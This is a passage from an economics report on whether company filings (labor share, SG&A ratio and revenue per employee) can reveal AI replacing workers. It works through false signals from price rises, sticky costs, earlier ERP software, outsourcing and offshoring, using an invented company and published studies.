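| Exports as a share of revenue, +10 points | −1.7 to −2.0 points |
| Intangible assets as a share of all assets, +10 points | −2.2 to −2.5 points |
| Research and development spending as a share of revenue, +1 point | −1.0 to −1.1 points |

Testing the explanations together gave nearly the same results, so the earlier studies probably didn't exaggerate much by testing them one at a time. But when Harrison looked at changes over five years, only exports still had a clear link to the labor share. The five-year test is more relevant here because a warning signal depends on changes.

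The results also differ by country. As markets became more concentrated, labor shares rose in Sweden, where unions represent 65% of workers, and fell in the other four countries, where unions represent less than 20%. Harrison attributes this difference to strong unions, which can win workers part of the extra profit. Exports were associated with lower labor shares in Sweden and higher ones in Hungary and South Korea.

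Research and development spending is a poor measure of AI adoption. A bank that subscribes to an AI service may do no research at all, while a drug company with a large laboratory may use little AI. Harrison also counts companies that don't report research spending as spending nothing. Her results are more informative about technology in general than about the kind of substitution that filings might reveal.

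### What each explanation would leave in a filing

**Market power.** A *markup* is the ratio of a product's price to the cost of making one more unit. In the simple model Kehrig and Vincent use, the labor share equals labor's weight in production divided by the markup. If the weight is 0.66, raising the markup from 1.10 to 1.20 lowers the labor share from 60% to 55%, even though the same workers do the same work. They cite several studies that found rising markups, but also one that found most of the rise disappears when large and small companies are weighted properly.

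**Power over wages.** An employer with few local rivals can pay its workers less than they would earn elsewhere. But Kehrig and Vincent found that plants with low labor shares paid about the same wages as others nearby in their industry, so employers' power over wages is unlikely to explain the fall in manufacturing's labor share.

**Cheaper equipment.** When machines become cheaper, companies buy more of them. This lowers the labor share only if companies replace workers with machines so readily that spending on machines rises relative to pay, meaning that the *elasticity of substitution* between the two is above one. Donangelo and colleagues cite estimates of 0.7 or lower for individual companies, which would mean that cheaper machines raise the labor share. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation (machines taking over people's tasks, with robots the best-studied example) lowers the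 labor share whatever the elasticity.

**Moving work elsewhere.** Some economists attribute much of the decline to offshoring, which can also lower a company's labor share without any technology.

The invented company shows how similar these explanations can look in a filing. The table compares the earlier case, in which AI replaces 200 people, with three others: the company raises its prices by 3% while its costs stay the same, grows by 25% without adding to its 1,000 overhead staff, or cuts average pay by 4%.

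| | Headcount | Average pay | Revenue per employee | Labor cost share | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 | 40.0% | 61.5% |
| AI replaces 200 people | 3,800 | $100,000 | $263,000 | 38.0% | 59.0% |
| Prices rise 3% | 4,000 | $100,000 | $258,000 | 38.8% | 58.8% |
| Sales grow 25%, overhead staff don't | 4,750 | $100,000 | $263,000 | 38.0% | 58.5% |
| Pay falls 4% | 4,000 | $96,000 | $250,000 | 38.4% | 59.1% |

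The labor share falls to about 59% in every case. Lower pay is easy to distinguish from AI replacement once companies report pay. Headcount can't distinguish a price rise from AI that allows a company to grow without hiring, because it stays the same in both cases. Growth with fixed overhead is the hardest case because it produces nearly the same ratios as AI replacement, even though the company has added 750 jobs. An industry price index wouldn't show the price rise if the company raised its prices alone, as the plants Kehrig and Vincent studied often did.

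#### Owners who turn pay into profit

One explanation for the fall in the labor share would not show up in the filings of large listed companies. Changes in US tax law have encouraged many private businesses to switch from ordinary corporations to partnerships or S corporations, whose profits are taxed on the owners' personal returns. For example, a doctor who owns a clinic and used to draw a salary of $400,000 might, after the switch, take $150,000 as salary and $250,000 as profit. The clinic's labor income then falls by $250,000, although the doctor does the same work for the same total income.

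The economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick estimate that changes in companies' legal form account for about a third of the decline in the labor share, as Jared Bernstein, a former adviser to President Biden, reports in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* (2026). Much of the missing pay is in professional services, finance and health care, where owners often do the work themselves. Kehrig and Vincent found that changes in legal form played almost no role in manufacturing, where owners presumably do so less often.

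Filings have an advantage here because Microsoft can't relabel its engineers' salaries as profit in this way. But this also means the labor share of listed companies can diverge from the national labor share for reasons unrelated to AI use.

### The national labor share in 2026

The national labor share began falling long before AI spread. Manufacturing's share had already fallen by about 20 points by 2012, and Zidar and Zwick's figures show a sharp drop in the corporate sector since 2000. Some commentators connect the national share's record low of 52.8% to AI, whose spread coincides with it.

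The national labor share has fallen by more than nine points since the 1980s, and AI would have to replace a great many workers to account for much of that decline. If AI took over 1% of all paid work, with no loss of output and no new jobs, the labor share would fall by about half a point.

Inflation can also lower the labor share when prices and productivity together grow faster than pay. Suppose average hourly pay rises 3.5%, prices rise 3% and output per hour rises 2%. The labor share then falls by about 1.5%, for instance from 54% to 53.2%. If prices had risen by only 1.5%, the share wouldn't have changed. Bernstein notes that inflation caused by war was outpacing wages in 2026, which lowers the labor share whether or not companies use AI. Productivity growth has the same effect on the share whether it comes from AI, better logistics or a recovery in demand.

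Bernstein finds it unusual that the labor share is now falling despite low unemployment. Before 2000, it generally rose when unemployment was low, because workers could bargain for more. A weak economy is therefore an unlikely cause of the current decline, but several other causes could explain it, including weaker bargaining power, higher markups and AI.

The growth of companies that sell AI can also lower the national labor share, even if AI replaces no one. Nvidia earns so much per employee that even generous salaries take up little of its income. As companies like it grow, they lower the national share in the same way as the industrial bakery, even while adding staff.

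## Selling, general and administrative expense

The SG&A ratio is the only one of the three ratios that outsiders can update every quarter for most US companies.

SG&A also covers types of work that AI can now do. Companies usually record their sales, marketing, finance, human resources and legal staff there, and often customer support too. When the invented company replaced 200 support workers with AI, its SG&A fell by 5.6% and its total expenses by only 1.7%, so SG&A gives the stronger signal.

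But SG&A also includes most costs of running a business that aren't directly tied to making a product, and many of them can change as much as payroll does.

### What else the line contains

To see what moves SG&A, Andrea Eisfeldt and Dimitris Papanikolaou (2013) read an annual report from each company in the S&P 500, picking a random year between 2000 and 2005 for each. The results are in the internet appendix to *Organization Capital and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*. About 350 of the reports discussed SG&A. In these, the companies gave no breakdown in dollars, but they named the main expenses that had changed the total since the previous year.

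| Expense named | Companies |
|---|---|
| Wages and salaries, without details | 163 |
| Executive pay, bonuses and sales commissions | 139 |
| Employee benefits, including severance | 114 |
| Sales and distribution staff | 106 |
| Advertising, branding and promotion | 94 |
| Restructuring or reorganization | 86 |
| Acquisitions and joint ventures | 85 |
| Rent or insurance | 82 |
| Lawsuits and other legal costs | 78 |
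| Consultants and professional advisers | 66 |
| Customers' unpaid bills | 66 |
| Technology systems | 64 |

Pay is at the top of the list, but dozens of companies named each of the other costs. A $14m legal settlement would cancel a year of the invented company's savings from replacing 200 people. A $14m cut in advertising would lower its SG&A ratio to 23.6%, as the AI service did, while keeping all 4,000 employees.

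Share-based pay can move the ratio even when neither staffing nor spending plans change. Suppose the company gives its office staff 100,000 new shares every year, which they earn over four years, and the share price is $100. The yearly expense is $10m. If the price doubles and stays there, the expense climbs to $20m over the next four years, which adds one percentage point to the SG&A ratio. So if investors push up the share price because they expect savings from AI, the ratio rises. (Companies that award a fixed dollar amount rather than a fixed number of shares avoid this.)

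Rent is slower to change. A company that replaces 200 office workers may eventually need less space, but it usually keeps paying rent until the lease ends.

Companies also differ in which costs they include in SG&A. Two companies with identical staff and $1,000m of revenue each might report SG&A ratios of 25% and 20% because the first records its $50m support department in SG&A and the second records it in cost of sales. Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou found 27 companies that reported no SG&A.

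Compustat usually counts research and development as part of SG&A, even when the company reports it on a separate line. If both companies spend $80m on research, their ratios in Compustat are 33% and 28%. An analyst who takes one company's ratio from its 10-K and another's from Compustat could therefore find a gap of 8 points or more between companies that operate identically.

For a company that reports research separately, the Compustat version avoids one false alarm. When the invented company moved 200 support workers into research, the SG&A ratio in its own accounts fell from 25.0% to 23.6%. In Compustat, the total would still include their pay, and the AI bill would raise the ratio by 0.6 points. But Compustat's figure also rises when a company expands its research, which can hide savings in the office.

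From 2027, the new expense footnote will separate pay from the other costs in SG&A, so changes in advertising, rent and lawsuit costs should no longer be mistaken for changes in pay. Pay will still rise and fall with the business cycle.

### Why the ratio rises when sales fall

Anderson, Banker and Janakiraman (2003), in *Are Selling, General, and Administrative Costs “Sticky”?*, studied 7,629 US companies in Compustat from 1979 to 1998. Sales fell in 27% of the yearly records, which gave them plenty of downturns to compare with years of growth. They estimated this equation:

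log change in SG&A = β₀ + β₁ × log change in sales + β₂ × D × log change in sales

D is 1 in years when a company's sales fall and 0 otherwise, so β₁ measures how SG&A responds to sales growth, and β₁ + β₂ measures how it responds to a sales decline. They found that SG&A rises 0.55% for each 1% increase in sales but falls only 0.35% for each 1% decrease. They call costs that behave this way *sticky*.

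Besides the cost of rehiring later, layoffs mean severance pay and can hurt the morale of remaining staff, so managers may prefer to keep idle employees for a while. Some may also dislike dismissing colleagues or running a smaller department.

The table shows what the two estimates imply for the invented company if its sales fall by 10% and then recover. In the third row, the company also replaces 200 support workers with AI during the same downturn, excluding severance.

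| | Revenue | SG&A | SG&A ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $1,000m | $250m | 25.0% |
| Sales fall 10% | $900m | $241m | 26.8% |
| Sales fall 10% and AI replaces 200 people | $900m | $227m | 25.2% |
| Sales recover, no AI | $1,000m | $256m | 25.6% |

In the downturn, SG&A falls by almost $9m. If all of that saving comes from staff, the company has cut nearly 90 jobs, yet its SG&A ratio has risen by 1.8 points. Severance would raise the ratio further. If AI replaces another 200 people in the same year, the ratio still ends slightly above where it started, so someone watching for a fall in the ratio would miss the substitution.

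The recovery creates the opposite error, a false sign of AI replacement. The ratio falls by 1.2 points as sales return, even though the company is spending more on SG&A. That is nearly as much as the 1.4-point drop that AI replacement causes in a normal year.

Stickiness accounts for only about 30% of the ratio's rise in the downturn. Even if SG&A fell by 0.55% for each 1% drop in sales, as fast as it rises in good times, the ratio would reach 26.3%, because much of SG&A doesn't depend on sales in the short run. The estimates also include an upward drift in SG&A of about 5% a year at constant sales, not adjusted for the inflation of the period. The example omits this drift, which would make the ratio rise more.

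Anderson and colleagues warn that the common practice of comparing SG&A ratios over time or between companies can mislead because it assumes that these costs move in proportion to sales. They find that the problem is smaller over longer periods.

| Length of period | SG&A rise per 1% increase in sales | SG&A fall per 1% decrease in sales |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.55% | 0.35% |
| Two years | 0.68% | 0.52% |
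| Three years | 0.71% | 0.62% |
| Four years | 0.74% | 0.71% |

Over four years the asymmetry almost disappears, but that is too long to wait for an early warning. SG&A is also less sticky in a second straight year of falling sales, presumably because managers no longer expect customers to come back soon. It is stickier at companies that employ more people per dollar of sales, which are also those where AI could replace the most labor.

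Companies vary too much for an analyst to correct one company's ratio using these averages. When the researchers estimated the equation separately for 1,817 companies, β₂ averaged −0.24, with a standard deviation of 0.86. Some of that spread is noise from short records, but many companies clearly don't follow the average. Changes in sales explained only 37% of the yearly variation in SG&A across the full sample. *Additional Evidence on the Sticky Behavior of Costs* (2016) notes that studies limited to one industry have found little or no stickiness, unlike studies of large samples.

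AI could make SG&A less sticky. Anderson and colleagues suggest that managers can make costs easier to adjust by using temporary staff or outsourcing. An AI service that charges by usage should have the same effect, since its bill shrinks when customers ask fewer questions. If a company's SG&A falls unusually fast in the next recession, that might be a sign that it has replaced employees with AI, though outsourcing would look the same.

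### Spending that builds the organization

A lower SG&A ratio can mean that a company does its office work more cheaply, or that it is investing less in itself. Training a sales team, setting up a distribution system or building a brand costs money this year and brings in revenue for years afterwards, but accounting rules require companies to deduct most of this spending from profit immediately, as part of SG&A.

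Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou call the result of such spending *organization capital*. It consists of know-how and working practices that are specific to a company and that its key staff carry with them, so some of it leaves when they do. To estimate it, they treat SG&A as an investment that loses 15% of its value each year:

organization capital this year = 85% of last year's organization capital + this year's SG&A, adjusted for inflation

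If the invented company spends $250m a year on SG&A and prices don't change, its organization capital settles at $250m ÷ 0.15, or about $1,670m, where each year's spending exactly replaces what wears out.

To check the measure, they compared 50 companies with high organization capital for their industry to 50 with low organization capital. The loss of key personnel was listed as a risk in the 10-Ks of 48% of the first group and 20% of the second. Companies with more organization capital also spent more on information technology and scored higher in an independent survey of management quality, though the survey result was only borderline significant. Huang, Seow and Shangguan (2011) found in *Intangible Investments and the Pricing of Corporate SGA Expenses* that SG&A improves later operating performance at companies that invest heavily in intangibles.

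These findings support the idea that SG&A contains investment, but they don't show how much of it is investment. Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou acknowledge that some SG&A isn't investment and that its contents vary by industry, so they rank companies only against others in the same industry.

Their measure also doesn't distinguish a company that works more efficiently from one that underinvests in its future. If AI cuts the invented company's SG&A from $250m to $236m a year, its estimated organization capital falls by 3% over five years and eventually by almost 6%, even if the AI answers customers just as well as the support staff did. Cutting $14m a year from training would produce the same estimate. The difference would appear later, in sales or in the quality of the work. Klarna's chief executive, for example, said that too much focus on cost had hurt the company's service.

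Both explanations can be true. A company that uses AI instead of hiring junior analysts saves their pay, which is labor substitution. It also stops training the people who would have become its senior analysts, which is under-investment. The SG&A ratio falls by the same amount whichever matters more.

Organization capital also affects how SG&A behaves in a downturn. Using 55,769 yearly records of US listed companies from 1979 to 2009, Venieris and colleagues (2015) found that SG&A was sticky at companies with high organization capital, meaning it fell less when sales shrank than it rose when they grew, while at companies with low organization capital it fell more than it rose. That would make sense if managers are slower to cut spending they see as an investment.

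SG&A spending may also affect which companies adopt AI. According to *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which examines business customers of ChatGPT, public companies with more accumulated SG&A per employee were more likely to become adopters. The link halves and is no longer statistically significant when the sample excludes technology companies and others that spend heavily on research. Still, studies that compare the SG&A ratios of adopters and other companies need to allow for the possibility that the ratios differed before anyone adopted AI.

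### Earlier office software

In the 1990s, many companies installed enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which runs accounting, purchasing, orders and staff records from one shared database. They expected it to automate clerical tasks, so it is a useful precedent for AI in the office.

Poston and Grabski (2000), in *The Impact of Enterprise Resource Planning Systems on Firm Performance*, used press releases to find 50 companies that had installed such systems between 1993 and 1997. To match each one, they looked for a company of similar size in the same industry that hadn't installed a system. They compared the year before installation with each of the three years after it, leaving out the installation period, which averaged about a year and a half.

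| | Year before | One year after | Two years after | Three years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SG&A ratio, ERP companies | 24.8% | 26.1% | 26.0% | 23.1% |
| SG&A ratio, comparison companies | 25.4% | 25.9% | 24.5% | 24.6% |
| Employees per $1m of revenue, ERP companies | 5.6 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Employees per $1m of revenue, comparison companies | 8.3 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

The SG&A ratio of the ERP companies rose after installation, although only the first-year increase was significant, and only weakly. Only 26 of the 50 companies had figures for the third year, which makes the apparent improvement that year misleading. Poston and Grabski found practically no change when they compared those 26 companies with their own starting point. The change in the ratio did not differ significantly between the two groups in any of the three years.

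The ERP companies did, however, need fewer employees per dollar of revenue in every year after installation. The comparison companies seemed to cut even more, which would suggest that the software wasn't the cause. But their figures are hard to trust, because a one-third drop in employees per dollar of revenue doesn't fit with an average headcount of 38,500 in both the year before and the year after, while average revenue fell.

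Poston and Grabski suggest that the companies may have saved on clerks while hiring expensive software engineers, and that repairs and adjustments continued after the official end of installation. If so, the cost moved from one kind of office work to another within SG&A, much as an AI bill can replace a salary. Their later article, *Financial impacts of enterprise resource planning implementations* (Poston and Grabski, 2001), again found no significant improvement in the SG&A ratio in any of the three years, but it found a significant fall in employees relative to revenue in all three, so headcount was the more sensitive indicator for this technology.

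Their sample was small and included only companies that had announced their new software. Three years may also have been too short, since industry experts at the time expected the systems to take four or five years to pay off. Hitt, Wu and Zhou (2002), in *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning*, found that companies investing in ERP tended to perform better on a wide range of financial measures. Companies can perform better without lowering overhead, so both results can be right.

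Research on computing in general is divided. Shin's *Does information technology improve coordination?* (1999) found that higher spending on information technology went with markedly lower coordination costs, the costs of organizing work and dealing with suppliers. Poston and Grabski expected such savings to show up mostly in SG&A, but they also cite earlier research linking more technology spending to lower production costs and higher overhead.

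Technology can also affect the ratio by raising revenue. In a study summarized in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impact of IT Investments on Profits*, an extra $1 of technology spending per employee was associated with $12.22 more in sales per employee and a negligible effect on operating expenses. If better software raised the invented company's revenue by 5% and left its SG&A at $250m, the ratio would fall to 23.8%, almost the same as after the AI layoffs, without any job cuts.

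### Averages and typical companies

The Hackett Group (2026), a consulting firm that sells AI services, puts the median SG&A ratio in 2025 at 16.2% for the 1,000 largest listed companies in North America outside financial services, and at 13.4% in Europe. Both are five-year highs. If AI had already replaced much of the office labor at the typical large company, the median should have fallen, unless higher spending on AI or other SG&A items had offset the savings.

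Changes in revenue growth also complicate this reading. In December 2025 The Hackett Group reported that median SG&A as a share of revenue at US companies had risen from 13.7% to 14.3%, mostly because revenue growth had slowed. In the later North American study, revenue growth had risen to 4.4%, and SG&A grew faster than revenue at 51.6% of companies, down from 62.0%.

The median matters because a few companies with very high overhead can pull up the average, as young biotechnology companies do with the labor share. *What Capital After Labor?* (Kwan Soo Shin, 2026) provides an example from the accounts of 365 listed companies in South Korea.

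| | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean SG&A ratio | 18.3% | 20.1% | 18.3% | 19.5% | 20.1% |
| Median SG&A ratio | 10.4% | 12.3% | 11.0% | 10.9% | 12.4% |

The mean is nearly 8 points above the median in most years. In 2023 the mean rose by 1.2 points while the median slipped by 0.1, so anyone following only the mean would have wrongly concluded that the typical company's overhead ratio was growing. The median then rose by 1.4 points in 2024, so Shin's description of a stable median and a widening gap fits the years up to 2023 better than the whole period.

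The data can't support Shin's interpretation that the rise is a sign of AI adding to overhead. The study measures AI use with a single national figure for each year, so it can't compare companies that use AI heavily with those that don't. The number of companies in the data also grew from 292 in 2018 to 363 in 2024, and the added companies may account for some of the change.

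## Outsourcing and offshoring

If the invented company hands the work of the same 200 support staff to an outside contractor instead of an AI service, its payroll falls by the same $20m, and it pays the contractor $14m a year. Revenue per employee rises to $263,000 and the labor cost share falls to 38.0%. Both figures match the AI case because neither ratio includes payments to suppliers. But AI has replaced nobody, since the contractor's staff still answer customers' questions.

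Outsourcing is the hardest false alarm to rule out. An analyst can check a price rise against a price index, or a recovery against the company's rivals, but outsourcing and AI both reduce headcount and pay and increase purchases. The labor share and the SG&A ratio differ between the two cases only because the contractor charges more than the AI provider. If both charged $14m, every ratio would be identical.

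Domestic outsourcing means hiring a contractor in the same country. Offshoring means moving work abroad, either to a foreign supplier or to the company's own staff in another country. The table uses assumed costs of $9m for a foreign supplier to do the work and $30,000 for each of the company's own staff abroad.

| | Headcount | Revenue per employee | Labor cost share | Labor share | SG&A ratio |
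|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4,000 | $250,000 | 40.0% | 61.5% | 25.0% |
| AI service, $6m | 3,800 | $263,000 | 38.0% | 59.0% | 23.6% |
| Domestic contractor, $14m | 3,800 | $263,000 | 38.0% | 59.7% | 24.4% |
| Foreign supplier, $9m | 3,800 | $263,000 | 38.0% | 59.3% | 23.9% |
| Own staff abroad, $6m | 4,000 | $250,000 | 38.6% | 59.4% | 23.6% |

When the company moves work to its own staff abroad, its worldwide headcount stays at 4,000, so revenue per employee doesn't falsely signal that AI has replaced labor. The labor cost share still falls because the new staff earn less, and the SG&A ratio reaches the same level as it would have if AI had done the work.

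Employment statistics would record these cases differently. With a domestic contractor, total US employment barely changes, and 200 jobs move from the company's industry to the contractor's. With either form of offshoring, the United States loses 200 jobs, and an analyst who read the ratios as a warning would correctly identify the job losses but wrongly attribute them to AI.

### Jobs that move to another employer

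*The Rise of Domestic Outsourcing* (Goldschmidt and Schmieder, 2016) uses German social security records to follow workers from 1975 to 2009. The share of West German workers employed by temp agencies or by cleaning, security and logistics contractors rose from 2% to almost 8% by 2008. The share of cleaners who worked for cleaning firms rose from about 10% in 1975 to almost 40% in 2008. Over the same period, the share of large retail sites with a cleaner on their own payroll fell from about 82% to about 20%. The share of all workers in cleaning, security and logistics occupations stayed roughly constant, so the work hadn't disappeared.

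They also found about 1,000 cases in which a group of at least ten workers left a large employer together and reappeared the next year at a contractor, most likely doing the same jobs in the same place. Their daily wages fell by about 10% compared with those of similar workers who weren't outsourced, but they worked just as many days a year. The old employer's headcount and payroll shrank, although the same people were still doing the work.

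Company accounts can also be misleading about when outsourcing happened. In 2005 the carmaker Daimler moved several staff cafeterias into a separate company, which it owned outright at first and later sold in parts. A group's accounts include the staff of companies it controls, so a move like this affects the group's headcount only when it sells the subsidiary, possibly years after the decision to outsource.

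The United States shows a similar trend. The Upjohn Institute's *Lower Wage Service Jobs* reports that business service firms employed 2% to 3% of cleaning and security workers in 1950 and 25% to 30% by 2015. It also cites a preliminary estimate that outsourced American workers earn 2% to 5% less, a smaller loss than in Germany.

Factories have outsourced core production jobs too. Dey and Houseman (2025), in *The Rise of the Contract Workforce in U.S. Manufacturing*, estimate that staffing agencies supplied 1.7% of production and material-moving workers in US factories in 1990 and 10.0% in 2015. Factories' own employment in these jobs fell sharply from 1990 to 2018, and the switch to agency workers accounts for more than 22% of that fall. In chemicals, plastics, fabricated metals and transportation equipment, the number of employees in these jobs fell but the total including agency workers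 rose, so using employee headcounts to measure automation would have given the wrong direction of change.

Dey and Houseman had to estimate where agency workers were placed, because employers report only their own employees. Their main method assumes that industries in the same area use agency workers in proportion to their own staff in each occupation. A second method, which relaxes this assumption, gave very similar results.

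These wage effects are small compared with the saving in the invented company's example. If the contractor paid the 200 workers 10% less than before and charged only for their pay, the bill would be $18m, not $14m. The SG&A ratio would fall only to 24.8% and the labor share to 60.1%, while revenue per employee would still rise to $263,000. Contractors can also save in other ways, such as by offering fewer benefits or sharing staff between clients. Still, a jump in revenue per employee with little change in the SG&A ratio is more typical of domestic outsourcing than of cheap AI, although an $18m AI bill would produce the same pattern.

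Companies sometimes lay off workers when they outsource their jobs. *The Displacement Effects of Domestic Outsourcing* examines reforms in Brazil in 1993 and 1994, after which companies laid off their security guards and kept their other workers. The guards' employment recovered within five years, but their wages stayed about 12% lower. A company that lays off a whole occupation and keeps its other workers looks much like one that has replaced that occupation with AI.

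Mexico's 2021 ban on domestic outsourcing tested the same mechanism in reverse. In *Outsourcing Policy and Worker Outcomes*, Estefan, Gerhard and colleagues (2026) found that the ban raised labor's share at manufacturers without affecting total labor costs, employment, output or productivity. So a change in who formally employs workers can move the labor share even when the work stays the same.

Much of this cancels out across a whole economy because contractors' payrolls count too. Giannoni and Mertens (2019) conclude in *Outsourcing, Markups and the Labor Share* that domestic outsourcing is an important reason for falling labor shares in many US industries but matters little for the national figure. *Outsourcing, Inequality and Aggregate Output* finds a larger effect in France, where a model based on company records implies that outsourcing lowered the national labor share by 3 percentage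 points between 1997 and 2007. In that model, contractors pay lower wages, so workers don't recover all of their lost income as pay elsewhere.

### Offshoring

The best-known evidence that offshoring lowers the labor share comes from Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin's *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013). They studied the payroll share, which leaves out the self-employed and so resembles the labor share of a listed company. It fell from an average of 57.1% of US business value added between 1948 and 1987 to 53.3% between 2010 and 2012.

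An industry's *import exposure* is the percentage by which its value added would have to rise if the United States made everything it imports. Across 59 industries, an industry whose import exposure rose by 10 points more than another's typically had an 8.7-point larger fall in its payroll share. Import exposure rose by an average of about 3.8 points, which corresponds to a 3.3-point fall in the payroll share (3.8 × 0.87), or most of the national decline.

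Payroll shares did not fall more in industries that bought equipment whose prices fell faster, although they should have if cheap machines were replacing workers. Changes in union coverage explained almost nothing more once the comparison included imports.

Elsby and colleagues warn that the link between imports and the decline in labor's share of income doesn't prove that imports caused it. Import exposure explains only 22% of the differences in that decline between industries, and they note that new technology and imports of parts may be connected. For example, a factory may automate one stage of production and move another abroad at the same time. The decline also came mainly from manufacturing and trade, so the estimate may not apply to call centers or accounting departments.

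Later research disputes the size and even the direction of the effect. Abdih and Danninger, economists at the International Monetary Fund, attribute most of the fall in the US labor share to the automation of routine tasks and put trade second. Giannoni and Mertens find that offshoring modestly raises the US labor share at first, because imported inputs take relatively little labor to make. Suppose a country has value added of $1,000m and pays $600m of it to workers. Its companies then import parts worth $100m that they used to make at home with $50m of labor. Pay falls to $550m, but value added falls to $900m, so the labor share rises from 60% to 61.1%.

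The labor share of the company that offshores can move the other way. The invented company's support department was nearly all labor, so sending its work to a foreign supplier lowers the company's labor share to 59.3%. The direction depends on whether the work a company moves abroad is more or less labor-intensive than the rest of its business.

#### US and worldwide headcount since 2023

Data on headcount by country can help distinguish job losses caused by AI from those caused by offshoring. Revelio Labs' *AI Enthusiasm Is Driving a Jobless Stock Market Boom* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 rose about 86% between the start of 2023 and April 2026, while the companies in the index reduced their US employment and barely increased their worldwide employment. Revelio Labs concludes that outsourcing doesn't explain the gap between share prices and jobs.

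That conclusion goes further than the data allow. A worldwide headcount misses any work that went to contractors, at home or abroad, and it doesn't rule out offshoring to a company's own foreign staff. For example, a company with 100 employees in the United States and 50 abroad might have 98 and 53 a few years later. Its worldwide headcount would have grown by less than 1%, but its foreign staff would have grown by 6%. If the worldwide figure includes US staff, as it seems to, the S&P 500 companies must together have added more people abroad than they lost at home.

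Revelio Labs doesn't publish the headcounts behind the comparison, so the size of this shift is unclear. Share prices are also a poor measure of output because they reflect the profits investors expect.

### When AI replaces contractors first

Outsourcing can also hide labor substitution. Companies may find it easier to replace contractors than employees, since they can let a contract end without paying severance. Claudia Macaluso's *How Domestic Outsourcing Affects the Labor Market* (Richmond Fed, 2023) describes evidence that companies do cut outsourced workers first. When a US factory's productivity changes, its outsourced employment responds within the same year and twice as strongly as its payroll employment, which responds a year later.

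*Outsourcing Dynamism* (2023) found that the share of revenue the average factory spent on outsourced labor rose by 85% between 2006 and 2017, while the share spent on payroll rose by 10%. In any given year, half of factories hire some workers through a temp agency. The data predate generative AI and show how factories react to productivity changes in general. But if office employers behave the same way, a ratio based on employees may not move until a year or so after AI starts taking over work.

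#### Freelancers and AI spending

In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) looked for this kind of replacement in payments that businesses made through Ramp, where Stevens works, from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. Stevens tracked spending on online labor marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr, where companies hire freelancers, and on the AI providers OpenAI and Anthropic. The sample includes only businesses that used the marketplaces in both of the first two quarters of 2022.

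| Share of total spending | Fourth quarter of 2021 | Third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Online labor marketplaces | 0.66% | 0.14% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0% | 2.85% |

More than half of the businesses that paid for freelancers through these online marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 paid for none three years later. AI's share of spending rose by more than five times as much as the marketplaces' share fell, so most of the AI spending must have been for something other than replacing these freelancers.

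To check whether the same companies were switching, Stevens grouped them by the share of their spending that went to the marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Heavy users of freelancers presumably had the most to gain from AI. Stevens then compared how spending changed in each group, controlling for lasting differences between companies and for changes that affected all of them in a given quarter.

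By the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of spending had fallen by 15 percentage points more in the most exposed group than in the least exposed one, and the AI share had risen by 0.8 points more. Stevens estimates that the most exposed companies spent an extra $0.03 on AI for each $1 they stopped spending on freelancers. The estimate is $0.30 for the next group, which had spent between half and three-quarters of its budget on the marketplaces.

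At the invented company, a $6m AI service replaces $20m of pay, which matches the estimate of $0.30 per dollar of pay replaced. At $0.03 per dollar, the service would cost $0.6m. The lower estimate is uncertain because the study's own numbers also give higher figures. Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about $0.05, and the 20- to 25-fold saving that Stevens reports implies $0.04 to $0.05. The $0.30 estimate is statistically significant only in the last quarter.

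There are several other reasons for caution:

- The most exposed companies were already spending unusually large amounts on freelancers in late 2021, so their spending might have dropped anyway. A company that happened to be running a big freelance project in spring 2022 would have spent less later without any help from AI.
- The data leave out AI from Google, Microsoft and others, as well as the cost of engineers who set up AI systems. Both omissions make AI look cheaper than it is.
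- The most exposed group consists of companies that spent at least three-quarters of their budget on the marketplaces. Stevens calls the groups quartiles, but few businesses can have been so dependent on freelancers when the average share was below 1%.

The study is good evidence that many businesses spent less on freelancers as they spent more on AI, but it doesn't establish how much AI it takes to replace a dollar of labor. Online freelancers do short, well-defined tasks such as writing and coding, which may be easier to hand to AI than an employee's whole job.

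#### An alarm at the wrong time

Suppose the invented company first outsources its support work and later replaces the contractor with AI. Revenue per employee and the labor cost share change when it hires the contractor, which is a false alarm, but not when AI takes over the work. The SG&A ratio and the labor share fall at the second step, but by less than a percentage point each. Klarna's customer service assistant is a real example of the second step, since most of the agents whose work it took over had worked for outsourcing firms.

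### Checks that a filing allows

When headcount or pay falls, an analyst can look elsewhere in the accounts for signs of where the work went. The table compares the four versions of the invented company's decision. The amounts are yearly, and suppliers are assumed to need as many people as the company did.

| Change | AI service | Domestic contractor | Foreign supplier | Own staff abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
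| Pay within SG&A | −$20m | −$20m | −$20m | −$14m |
| Other costs within SG&A | +$6m | +$14m | +$9m | 0 |
| Company's US headcount | −200 | −200 | −200 | −200 |
| Company's headcount abroad | 0 | 0 | 0 | +200 |
| Suppliers' headcount | 0 | +200 | +200 | 0 |

**Headcount by country** is the most reliable check, but it identifies only offshoring to the company's own staff. It can't show whether work went to AI, a contractor at home or a supplier abroad, and many companies don't publish it. Even published figures can suggest offshoring when a company is cutting support jobs in the United States because of AI and hiring engineers in India for unrelated reasons.

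Spending on purchased services can help an analyst distinguish AI from domestic outsourcing. The analyst can compare the rise in other costs with the fall in pay. In the table, other costs rise by 30% of the pay saved with AI, 45% with the foreign supplier and 70% with the domestic contractor. With the wage cuts that researchers have measured, the figure for a domestic contractor would often be closer to 90%. A low percentage therefore makes a domestic contractor unlikely, but it doesn't distinguish cheap AI from a cheap foreign supplier. A high percentage could mean a contractor or an expensive AI service.

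For most US companies, this check isn't possible until they publish the new expense footnote, and even then other changes can easily hide the difference. At the invented company, the contractor's bill is $8m higher than the AI provider's. A 10% cut in the company's $80m of non-pay SG&A costs, perhaps from less advertising, would offset that gap and make the contractor look like AI.

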